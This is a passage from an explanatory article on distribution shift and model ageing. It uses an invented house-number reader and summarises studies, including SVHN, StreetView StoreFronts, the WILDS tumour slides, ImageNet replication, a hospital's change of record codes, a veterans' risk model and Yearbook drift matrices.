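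Ben-David and colleagues tried a related bound on product reviews, using reviews of other goods to predict whether clothing reviews were positive or negative. They dropped both λ and the sampling term for the distance, but for books and DVDs the distance alone was still well above 1/2, the error rate of tossing a coin. They say their curves do not approximate the true error numerically. The curves had the right shape, though, and more distant kinds of product gave higher error, so such a bound may help in choosing between training sets even when its value is not a useful estimate of the error.

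Later bounds have mostly kept these problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 papers with bounds of this kind and found that none had computed its bound in full. They then computed four bounds themselves, on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays. All four came out above 1, too high to be informative. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to choose a starting point for the calculation. The tightest of these still needed target labels. The best bound that didn't need them weights each training example by how much more common such examples are when the model is in use. It assumes that the training data contain every kind of input the model will meet, and the experiment assumed that the weights were known exactly.

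New-style plates break that assumption because the training photographs contain none, and no finite weight can make up for their absence. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the definition of concept shift has the same problem. If an input never occurs in the training distribution, the probability of each answer given that input is undefined there, so a measure of how much that probability has changed could take any value. Their alternative measure compares the answers for nearby inputs instead of identical ones. It can be estimated from labelled data in both settings, but it depends on a limit to how sharply the model's output can change from one input to the next.

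*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proves that a different training objective removes the source error from the limit on target error, leaving only λ, a distance and a small allowance. For the reader, this would lower the limit by about two percentage points. In the worst case, no method that lacks target labels can avoid λ.

### Three points a year against 60% on the first day

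The accuracy formula avoids the looseness because it uses the reader's actual error rate on each style. Suppose the makers install the full house-number reader in two towns that each produce 100,000 photographs a year. In the first, all plates are old-style at launch, and the share of new-style plates rises by three percentage points a year. In the second, 60% of plates are new-style at launch, and that share stays constant.

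| Years after launch | Accuracy, first town | Mistakes so far, first town | Accuracy, second town | Mistakes so far, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 81.2% | 0 |
| 5 | 93.8% | 20,500 | 81.2% | 94,000 |
| 10 | 89.6% | 62,000 | 81.2% | 188,000 |
| 20 | 81.2% | 208,000 | 81.2% | 376,000 |

In year 20 the two towns have the same share of new-style plates and the same accuracy, so that day's errors would not distinguish them. Over the twenty years, a reader that kept its 98% accuracy would have made 40,000 mistakes. Drift added 168,000 in the first town, and deployment shift added 336,000 in the second. Drift added exactly half as many because the share of new-style plates in the first town rose steadily from zero to 60%.

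Drift can eventually cause more mistakes than an abrupt shift. After year 20, the first town has more mistakes per year than the second. If the share of new-style plates keeps rising until it reaches 100% at about year 33, the first town's total mistakes overtake the second's at about year 42. Few systems will stay in use that long without retraining, but a faster drift would reach the same point sooner.

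A random test set from the training photographs gives a launch score of 98% for both towns, but the score was not equally reliable in each. In the first town, it was correct on the day of release and almost correct for the following year, when accuracy averaged 97.6%. It then slowly became less accurate. No test at launch could have produced the 81.2% of year 20, because no photograph from before the launch showed a new-style plate.

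In the second town, the same score was 16.8 points too high from the first photograph the reader received. A hundred labelled photographs from the town would have been enough to expose this error, since they would have given an estimate with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The corrected figure would have stayed accurate as long as the share stayed at 60%. Of the two changes, this one did more damage over the first twenty years, but it was also the one that a small test could have detected before any parcels were misdirected.

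A reader trained on ten-year-old photographs of the drifting town would have both problems. It would start at 89.6% and go on falling.

### When slow change causes sudden failure

In the first town, the model's error rose slowly because the data changed slowly. The same holds whenever a new kind of example gradually replaces an old one and neither kind itself changes. An unchanged model has a fixed error rate on each kind, so its overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by each kind's share of the data, and it changes in proportion to the change in those shares.

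Fading paint, by contrast, changes every plate a little. Suppose that at launch, the stroke widths of digits in another town are normally distributed with a mean of 10 mm and a standard deviation of 1 mm. Weathering reduces the mean by 0.5 mm a year but doesn't change the standard deviation. The reader misreads every plate with strokes thinner than 6 mm and reads all the others correctly.

| Year | Mean stroke width | Error rate | Total variation distance from launch |
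|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 mm | 0.003% | 0 |
| 4 | 8 mm | 2.3% | 0.68 |
| 6 | 7 mm | 16% | 0.87 |
| 8 | 6 mm | 50% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 5 mm | 84% | 0.99 |

The paint thins at a constant rate, but the error rate barely rises for four years and then rises by more than 80 points in the next six. At launch, the threshold is four standard deviations below the mean, where there are almost no plates. By year 8 it is at the mean, where plates are most concentrated. An engineer who looked only at the error rate in year 4 would have seen an average rise of less than 0.6 points a year since launch and might have expected a rate of about 3.4% in year 6, but the actual rate is nearly five times that.

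None of this violates the total variation bound. Between years 4 and 10, the error rises by 82 points while the distance from launch grows by only 0.31, but the distance between the year 4 and year 10 distributions is 0.87. Over any single year, the bound allows a rise of 19.7 points, and the error rises by exactly that much in the twelve months around year 8. A drift of half a millimetre a year moves the distribution quickly, at more than six times the rate in the town where owners replace their plates.

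If the plates are more alike, the failure is more sudden. With a standard deviation of 0.25 mm and the same weathering, the error rate is 0.003% in year 6, 2.3% in year 7, 50% in year 8 and 98% in year 9. If all the plates were identical, gradual drift in the inputs would cause an abrupt failure, with no mistakes for eight years and then every plate becoming unreadable on the same day.

The longer the operators take to replace the reader, the higher its error rate climbs. For the plates with a standard deviation of 1 mm, suppose the operators start work on a replacement when the error rate reaches 2.3%, in year 4. If they need one year, the old reader's error rate will be 6.7% by the time they finish. If they need two years it will be 16%, and if they need four it will be 50%. Had they measured stroke width, they would have seen the same steady decline from the first year, early enough to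 replace the reader in time, but they would also have needed to know the reader's threshold.

### Large shifts that do no harm

A distribution can also move as far as possible without affecting accuracy. Suppose every owner in town paints the front door a colour that appears in none of the training photographs. The total variation distance from the training distribution is then 1, the maximum. If the model reads digits equally well on any door, its error rate is still 2%. The operators would not need to respond, even if the owners did all the painting in one night.

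When the correct answers stay the same, the change in the model's error rate is the sum, over all kinds of photograph, of the change in each kind's share times the model's error rate on that kind. For the plates at s = 0.30, this is 0.30 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.02, or 8.4 percentage points. Because the changes in share add up to zero, the error rate stays the same if the photographs that become more common are, on average, as easy for the model as those they replace. If they are easier, the error rate falls. For example, if the new-style plates were so clear that the reader got 99% of them right, complete replacement would raise its accuracy by one percentage point.

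The distance in the main theorem of Ben-David and colleagues partly allows for harmless shifts. They compare it with the Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, which is infinite when the two have no inputs in common. Their distance is large only if models in H also disagree about the inputs that don't overlap. This doesn't fully solve the problem for the painted doors, because H contains every model that training could have produced, probably including some that confuse a red door with a red digit. The distance may be large because of those models even if the reader in use has no such fault.

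A stable error rate can also hide harm to some people. If new plates on one estate cause more mistakes while better street lighting prevents as many elsewhere, accuracy across the town stays at 98% even though more residents of the estate lose parcels.

### Confidence and accuracy

Many models give each answer a probability, called their confidence. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match its results, so that about 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are correct. An unchanged model computes its confidence from the photograph alone, by rules it learned from the old distribution, so its confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. Operators without labels therefore can't rely on confidence to detect a drop in accuracy.

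Under pure concept shift, the model's confidence can't fall. The photographs of the renumbered streets are the same as before, so average confidence stays exactly the same while accuracy drops.

Under label shift, an unchanged model can become overconfident or underconfident. A calibrated reader that gives the dirty plate a 0.8 probability of being a 17 rather than a 77 becomes overconfident once the two numbers are equally common. If 17s instead become nine times as common as 77s, the correct probability is 0.9 and the reader is underconfident. In a worked example of underconfidence from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), accuracy drops only modestly, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.01 to 0.15.

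For new kinds of input, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) ran the experiment closest to the new-style plates, in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, such as dogs or fungi, from some subtypes of each category, then tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on most of the data sets, and by 7 to 13 points on a large collection of plant and animal species. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all the data sets. On 25 categories, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 91% to 61%, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%.

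If the house-number reader behaved similarly, its average confidence might be 98% on old-style plates and 90% on new-style ones. At s = 0.60, average confidence would be about 93% and accuracy 81.2%. An operator watching confidence would see a fall of about five points when accuracy had fallen by nearly seventeen.

Su and colleagues also tested whether any loss of accuracy would have had the same effect. They damaged images of the familiar subtypes until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unfamiliar ones. The damage lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 points for the unfamiliar subtypes. Confidence may therefore give less warning of errors on clean photographs of unfamiliar plates than on blurred photographs of familiar ones. On most of the data sets, confidence also became clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling it can't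 fix this, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers. The main results come from networks trained from scratch. Training first on a larger image collection reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

Even visibly damaged inputs may not lower a model's confidence enough to give a warning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to satellite images and tested classifiers built on 16 different image models. They also tried withholding any answer with low confidence. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy was 15%, yet this safeguard let nearly every answer through.

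## Measured losses when the setting changes at once

In the invented town where 60% of plates were new-style, the house-number reader's accuracy was 16.8 points below its launch score, starting with the first photograph. Researchers who moved real models to new settings have measured losses from almost nothing to about 30 points, and occasionally far more. One of the smallest losses comes from a public collection of house numbers.

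### House numbers from Google Street View

The Street View House Numbers collection (SVHN) contains digits from house numbers in Google's street photographs. The task is to identify which of the ten digits an image shows. The official split has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images, with a less-used extra set of 531,131 simpler images. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that the official training and test sets have different distributions.

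Xiao and colleagues used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare the training and test images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A network trained on other photographs turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart two sets of images are in the averages and covariances of those features. They drew two separate random samples of 10,000 images from the training set and one of the same size from the test set. The distance between the two training samples was 3.3, and the distance from training to test was 16.7. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, both distances were 5.2. When they pooled the SVHN training and test images, shuffled them and split them again, both distances were 3.3.

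The mismatch hardly affects digit classification. Classifiers trained on the official split and on the reshuffled one had similar losses on their test sets. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the test images all resemble some of the training images, but that "easy" kinds are more common in the test set. Most people use SVHN for classification, which would explain why no one had noticed the mismatch.

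The difference between the official training and test images matters a great deal for probabilistic generative models, which learn how probable each image is instead of which digit it shows. Researchers judge such a model by the probability it gives to test images, which is normally slightly lower than the probability it gives to its training images. On the official split, a diffusion model and one kind of variational autoencoder gave the test images the higher probability. Reshuffling the training and test images restored the usual order. So a model may score well on the official test set only because generative models tend to give those images a high probability, which doesn't necessarily make their digits easier to read.

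FID can show that two sets differ, but not why, so the result is not evidence that lettering on houses changed between them. The reshuffle suits the scoring of generative models, but it would hide any such change.

### Country, year and camera in StreetView StoreFronts

Two sets of photographs usually differ in several ways at once. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built a collection that changes one thing at a time. StreetView StoreFronts contains shopfronts cropped from Google's street photographs, and a model has to sort them into 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images all come from the United States, Mexico and Canada, from 2019 and from a newer camera system. One test set of 10,000 images matches the training images in all three respects. Four others of the same size each differ in one. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows:

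| Test images | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same countries, year and camera | 27.2% | |
| Older camera | 28.6% | 1.4 points |
| From 2018 | 28.3% | 1.1 points |
| From 2017 | 27.7% | 0.5 points |
| From France | 56.7% | 29.5 points |

If the images are independent, the difference between two of these error rates has a standard deviation of just over 0.6 points. The increase for 2017 could easily be due to chance. The increases for 2018 and the older camera are about two standard deviations each, and the increase for France is more than forty.

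The table does not prove that time does little harm. The test covers two years at most, and it runs backwards, with a model trained on photographs from 2019 and tested on earlier ones. Shopfronts may also change more slowly than other things models have to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues found no conspicuous and consistent sign of the year or the camera in the images, whereas French buildings and shopfronts looked noticeably different.

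"Country" is also a broad category. Countries may differ in the language of their signs and their mix of businesses as well as in their architecture, and the 29.5-point drop reflects all these differences combined. The shift certainly changes the inputs and may also change how often each label occurs.

Training on artificially altered copies of the images helped little. The best of the four methods tested reduced the error rate to 55.4% in France and 26.6% at home, so the gap was still 28.8 points.

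### Tumour detection in unfamiliar hospitals

*WILDS* (2020) is a set of benchmarks for distribution shifts that arise in practice. One uses microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The model predicts whether the middle of a small square of tissue contains any tumour. It is trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from the other two. According to earlier work that *WILDS* cites, hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, which changes the inputs. Label frequencies do not change, because half the squares in each set contain tumour.

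*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the benchmark's standard training procedure. The network was right on 96.6% of squares held back from the three training hospitals, but on only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new ones, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell 11 points more at one new hospital than at the other, so a single figure for the loss in a new hospital would be misleading.

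Some of the loss may have nothing to do with the change of hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the 302,436 training squares and the 33,560 held-back squares come from the same 30 slides, so the network had already seen other parts of every slide used to measure its 96.6% accuracy. Its accuracy on new slides from the three familiar hospitals would be a fairer starting point, and could well be lower. Lines of code from the same commit caused a similar problem. The sample from the new hospitals is also smaller than it looks, because the 85,054 squares from one of them come from only ten slides.

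The 2026 figures come from a network designed in 2016 and trained from scratch. Many current image models are instead pretrained on a large general collection of images and then adapted to the task. The figures don't measure how much pretraining would reduce the losses at these two hospitals.

Earlier evidence on pretraining is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues could not include pretraining in their StoreFronts comparison because they could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, but they did test it on another collection. They gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a well-known benchmark made up of photographs. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on photographs and 63.9% on renditions. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images reduced the error rate on renditions only to 62.8%.

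After pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures, a larger network's error rate on the renditions fell from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, so renditions may not have been new to this network. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they can't tell without examining the training pictures. The same problem arises with any model whose training data is too large or too secret to inspect. A small loss of accuracy on a test may mean that the model copes with new kinds of input, or that it had already seen similar inputs in training.

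A commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also performs very differently from one hospital to another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, evaluates the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Sepsis may be harder to predict among some hospitals' patients, so this range is not a measured loss. But a hospital that relied on an AUC from elsewhere could badly misjudge how well the model works on its own patients.

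### The ImageNet re-collection

In the best-known measurement of this kind, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to keep the setting the same by collecting a new test set exactly as the makers of ImageNet had collected the old one. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then paid online workers to pick out those that showed the named object, following the original instructions. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the 10,000 new images, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. A similar exercise with CIFAR-10 produced losses of 3 to 15 points.

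Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the losses, and a difference between the two distributions remained the most likely. Chance could not explain losses this large on 10,000 test images. A decade of tuning to the old test images was also an unlikely explanation, because the newest models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This doesn't exclude a constant loss from tuning that affects all models equally.

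To look for one, they used what they call selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its category. They made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
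| The highest in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of which correct images to keep changed accuracy by 14 points. The headline figure comes from the first row, where the average selection frequency was close to the 71% that Recht and colleagues measured for the old test set. By this measure, the two sets seemed equally easy for people, so the loss in accuracy looked like a failure of the models.

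*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the match was not as close as it seemed. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so chance affected the scores. An image that 60% of all workers would pick has a 38% chance of being picked by at least seven out of ten. The raw Flickr pool probably contained many such images. The old test set contained fewer, because its makers had already filtered it. Therefore, if an image from Flickr and one from the old test set had the same observed score, the Flickr image was likely to be harder to recognise.

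Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference and for the bias in the matching, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point loss remained unexplained. By their estimate, less recognisable photographs accounted for about 70% of the loss.

### Harder cases or poor transfer

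A rise in the share of hard photographs is still a distribution shift, and the extra mistakes harm users whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, because training data from the new setting should help if the model fails because it never learned that setting, and will help much less if the photographs are so blurred that any model would misread them.

The most direct way to separate the two is to train a second model in the same way on the same number of examples from the new setting. Write A(old, new) for the accuracy of a model trained on the old setting and tested on the new one, and so on. Then

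A(old, old) − A(old, new) = [A(old, old) − A(new, new)] + [A(new, new) − A(old, new)]

The loss in accuracy has two parts, the difference in difficulty between the old and new data and the model's failure to transfer. When every plate in town is new-style, the house-number reader's accuracy is 70% instead of 98%. Suppose that a reader trained only on new-style plates gets 90% of them right, because the digits are ornate. Then 8 of the 28 points come from harder plates and 20 from poor transfer. If it got only 72% right, 26 points would come from harder plates, and retraining would recover only 2. This measure of difficulty depends on the training method, since a better method might produce a reader that handles ornate digits easily.

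This comparison requires a labelled training set from the new setting, which many studies don't have. StreetView StoreFronts has only one training set, so we can't tell how much, if any, of its 29.5-point loss arises because French shopfronts are harder to classify for any model, including one trained in France. The figures for the two new hospitals have the same limitation. The satellite-image test in *Wild-Time* could make the comparison because it kept the later images fixed and varied the training data.

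Another approach is to test whether people also find the new cases harder. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, using the old and new images that were most difficult for the models. People's average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, which suggests that the new images were harder only for the models. But on ImageNet, the better measurement by Engstrom and colleagues showed that people also recognised the new images less readily. A human test is therefore informative only for the collection it covers. It also assumes that people and models find the same things difficult, which may not be true. For example, a person can use the context of the street to read a faded plate that is unreadable to a model shown only the plate.

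Researchers can also keep the cases the same and change only the form in which the model receives them. This is possible when an organisation alters how it records its data, as one hospital did in 2008.

### A hospital's change of record system

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied 21,877 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Their models used the first 24 hours of each patient's measurements to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. The public version of these records has false dates to protect patients, so earlier researchers had tested their models on random splits. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years and tested each model only on later patients.

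In 2008, the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for instance, changed from item 211 to item 220045. For a model trained on the old records, item 211 was now blank for every new patient, and the column that now held heart rate had been empty throughout training. No code from the old system appears in records from the new one, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of record is 1.

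Nestor and colleagues gave the models the same patients in two forms. One used the 181 original codes. For the other, clinical experts had grouped the codes into 68 medical concepts, so that both versions of heart rate went into one column. The table gives the largest fall in AUC between the first test year, 2003, and any later year:

| Model | Original codes | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
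| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Performance with the original codes fell rapidly in 2008. The random forest's AUC dropped by 0.29 with those codes but by only 0.06 with expert groups. Patients who were harder to predict should have lowered both about equally, so most of the forest's loss came from the new codes. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM, which lost 0.13 even with the groups. The groups may also have made the task easier in general, since they combine scattered measurements and leave fewer gaps. The random forest's average AUC over the test years was 0.85 with them and 0.76 without.

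The switch changed only how the hospital recorded the inputs. A heart rate of 90 meant the same for a patient's chances before and after it. The original codes put the two periods as far apart as possible, but a table of equivalent codes removed nearly all of the loss for logistic regression. Gradual changes in medical care could account for some of the remaining loss. So could a change in label frequencies, which can't be ruled out because Nestor and colleagues don't give death rates by year.

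Testing on random splits did little to reveal this loss. With the original codes, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on a random split and an average of 0.76 on future years. With expert groups, the corresponding figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

The hospital was not using any of these models. Nestor and colleagues retrained the models in the table for each test year on all earlier records, but most still did not recover quickly after 2008. Only the GRU-D began to recover, once it had about two years of records from the new system.

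### A deployed risk model and the COVID-19 pandemic

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the American health service for veterans uses. The model is a logistic regression that estimates each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Its makers trained it on records from 2016 and put it into service in January 2019. It ranks more than five million people, and several offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. Kolla and colleagues applied the unchanged model to records from each December and checked the outcomes the following March.

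| Date of scores | Patients who went into hospital or died | High-risk patients who did so (precision) | Share of all such cases flagged as high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| December 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

Performance did not change significantly over the first three years. Precision then fell by about four points in two years. Over the whole period, the number of people wrongly flagged as high-risk rose by an estimated 18,288.

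The fall in precision doesn't mean that the model became worse at ranking patients. Because it always flags about 10% of them,

precision = share of cases flagged × frequency of cases ÷ 0.10

If the model had flagged the same share of cases in December 2020 as in December 2018, the lower frequency alone would have reduced precision to about 14%, close to the observed 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues also report that AUC remained stable, but the model's estimated probabilities no longer matched outcomes among the highest-scoring patients.

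*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that models predicting deaths after surgery had a much worse trade-off between precision and the share of deaths found in the first wave of the pandemic, while AUC hardly changed for at least one type of model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the data came from one hospital with few patients in that wave, and only about 1% of surgical patients died.

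A count of alerts is even harder to interpret. Kolla and colleagues cite *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) as reporting that alerts from a widely used sepsis model increased early in the pandemic. More alerts may mean more false alarms, but even a perfect model would raise more alerts if more patients were severely ill.

For the veterans' model, both the inputs and the label frequencies changed. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital admissions and blood tests, mostly between the last two Decembers. Retraining the model without these inputs did not reduce the loss, so the shifts in them can't be the whole explanation.

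The study did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes also changed, but it may well have. If people avoided hospitals during the pandemic, a patient was less likely to be admitted than one with the same record in 2018, which is concept shift. The stable AUC doesn't rule this out. If every patient's chance of admission fell by the same proportion, their order by risk would stay the same, so a model could still rank them well while its predicted probabilities became too high.

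The date of the change is also uncertain. Kolla and colleagues measure the pandemic's effect from December 2019 to December 2020, when precision fell by 1.4 points. But a larger fall, of 2.7 points, had already occurred between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, so only the last few weeks can have overlapped with the first restrictions in the United States. Either those weeks had a very large effect, or something else had already reduced the number of hospital stays and deaths on record. One set of scores a year is too few to distinguish an abrupt change in March from a decline that began in January.

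## Measured losses as a model ages

To follow ageing in more detail than the five yearly scores of the veterans' model allow, researchers train many models, each on data up to a different date, and test every model on every period. They arrange the scores in a table called a drift matrix:

M_ij = score of the model trained on data up to period i and tested on period j

Take the town where the share of new-style plates rises by three percentage points a year. Suppose that three versions of the house-number reader all get 98% of old-style plates right. On new-style plates, the version trained up to year 0 gets 70% right, the version trained up to year 5 gets 88%, and the version trained up to year 10 gets 94%, because the later versions had more such plates to learn from. The (invented) matrix is then:

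| Trained up to | Tested on year 0 | Tested on year 5 | Tested on year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 98.0% | 93.8% | 89.6% |
| Year 5 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Year 10 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |

Each row gives the scores of one unchanged model over time. In the top row, the year 0 reader loses 8.4 points in ten years. Each column uses the same test photographs and varies only the training data, which separates the effect of old training data from that of harder plates. In the last column, the year 0 reader scores 7.2 points below the year 10 reader, so old training data accounts for 7.2 of the 8.4 points lost and harder plates for the other 1.2. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives each model's in-period accuracy, which is its accuracy on the last period it was trained on. Scores on future data are to the right of the diagonal.

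Under gradual drift, scores in the matrix fall little by little with distance to the right of the diagonal. If the change had instead been abrupt, with contractors replacing every plate in year 7, the year 0 and year 5 readers would both have failed in year 10, and the year 5 reader's more recent training would not have helped.

### Yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, computed drift matrices for 21 image models on Yearbook, a collection of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors. The task is to predict whether each pupil is labelled male or female. For each of 104 years between 1905 and 2013, they trained every model on the portraits up to that year, holding out 30% for testing. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

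Twelve of the models were trained only on the portraits. They come from four families, each in three sizes. Perceptrons have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks detect local patterns anywhere in a picture, and residual networks are a variant that is easier to train at greater depth. Vision transformers compare patches of the picture with one another. The other nine models are frozen encoders, networks that other teams had pretrained on large image collections. Holzinger and Colletti kept the pretrained parameters fixed and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

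| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy on future years | Loss from in-period accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 2.1 million | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Convolutional, medium | 0.5 million | 78.4% | 13.9 points |
| Convolutional, small | 0.09 million | 74.7% | 12.3 points |
| Perceptron, large | 2.1 million | 72.7% | 12.2 points |
| Perceptron, small | 0.1 million | 62.3% | 7.1 points |
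| Vision transformer, large | 2.2 million | 60.3% | 8.0 points |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 21.6 million | 57.9% | 7.9 points |

The two larger convolutional networks score about 92.8% on data from their training period and lose about 14 points on data from later years. The smallest perceptron loses only 7.1 points, but it starts from about 69%. The frozen encoders lose between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are the first to lose their meaning. They support this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's output. When they extended training from 1950 to 1970, the sensitive pixels of a convolutional network concentrated around the eyes, while those of a perceptron stayed spread over the whole picture, including the background. In their view, the model with the best score at training time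 "is often the least robust once deployed", so engineers should also consider how long a model will run before they retrain it.

"Robust" here means losing few points, but users care about how often the model is right. A model that guesses at random scores about 50% on these portraits in any year and loses nothing. The convolutional and residual networks trained on the portraits lose the most points, yet they hold the top six places for accuracy on future years. The large convolutional network's lead over guessing shrinks by about a third, from 42.7 points to 29.0, and the small perceptron's by slightly more than a third, from 19.4 to 12.3. DINOv3-S has the second-smallest loss in points but loses half of its lead.

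The ranking may change at very long range. When Holzinger and Colletti plotted accuracy against years since the training cutoff, the curves of the model families converged and then crossed, so the convolutional networks lost their lead on the most distant years. But by then every model was close to guessing. Only models trained up to 1933 or earlier could be tested at gaps of 80 years or more, and they had few portraits to learn from. For the 1905 cutoff, all 21 in-period scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests the test used only a handful of portraits.

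Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that the comparison between families is partly a comparison between sizes. The small perceptron loses 6.6 points less than the large convolutional network, but a perceptron of the same size as that network loses only 1.5 points less. Within the perceptron, convolutional and residual families, the smallest version loses the least. This fits a simpler explanation than theirs, that a model can lose only a little if it learned little from its period.

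The average loss also conceals large differences between training cutoffs:

| Family | Future accuracy, 1944 cutoff | Loss | Future accuracy, 1978 cutoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 80.3% | 16.7 points | 87.1% | −5.3 points |
| Residual | 82.0% | 16.2 points | 88.0% | −1.4 points |
| Perceptron | 70.0% | 12.4 points | 79.0% | −4.8 points |
| Vision transformer | 70.7% | 20.3 points | 73.7% | −5.9 points |
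| Frozen encoders | 67.2% | 21.4 points | 70.6% | −4.4 points |

With the 1944 cutoff, the frozen encoders lose more points than any other family, although averaged over all cutoffs they are among the steadiest. With the 1978 cutoff, every family does better on later portraits than on those from 1978, so the later portraits were apparently easier for these models. The exact gain is uncertain because the test set has only about 110 portraits for an average year. Averages over the whole matrix give more weight to early cutoffs, which have more future years to test on. If every cell is filled, models with cutoffs in the first 52 of the 104 years account for three quarters of the scores on future data.

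### Product reviews and scientific papers

Holzinger and Colletti ran the same test on text. In one task, models predicted the star rating of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The measure was squared error, averaged so that each rating counted equally. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors in period, but their errors grew the most. The smallest recurrent network's error rose from about 0.68 in period to 0.80 on future reviews. The error of networks that average all the words, ignoring their order, rose from about 0.76 to between 0.83 and 0.85, so the recurrent network still had lower error on average.

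The ranking reversed for models trained only on the first half of 2014. The small recurrent network's error rose from 0.79 in-period to 1.07 on future reviews, while a medium-sized averaging network's rose from 0.89 to 0.99. This is the best evidence for Holzinger and Colletti's account, since the network with the better in-period score became the worse choice. But these models also had the least training data and the longest period of future reviews to predict. When the training data extended up to the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks again had lower error on future reviews.

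In the other task, models sorted papers from arXiv, an online research archive, into seven subject categories. The families that Holzinger and Colletti trained started with an AUC between 97.2% and 98.1%, averaged over the categories, and lost only about 3 points on later years. Most frozen encoders lost about as much, though two lost 6.5 and 7.3. All the trained families processed text with RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019, so even a classifier with a cutoff of 2000 benefited from word associations learned from much later text. The row of a drift matrix gives the date of only the last stage of training, so a system built entirely in 2000 could lose more than the models measured here.

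### Dated photographs from Flickr

Pretraining creates the same difficulty for photographs, but a study of dated Flickr images gives some idea of how much performance a pretrained model loses as it ages. For *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) collected 951,176 images of 107 kinds of object, animal, plant and food. They grouped the images by upload date into five two-year periods, from 2007–2008 to 2019–2020, with a year's gap between periods. They trained a final layer on each period, using 200 images of each kind, and tested it on all five.

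| Pretrained network | Largest loss between periods |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 9.0% |
| DINOv2, pretrained without labels | 7.2% |
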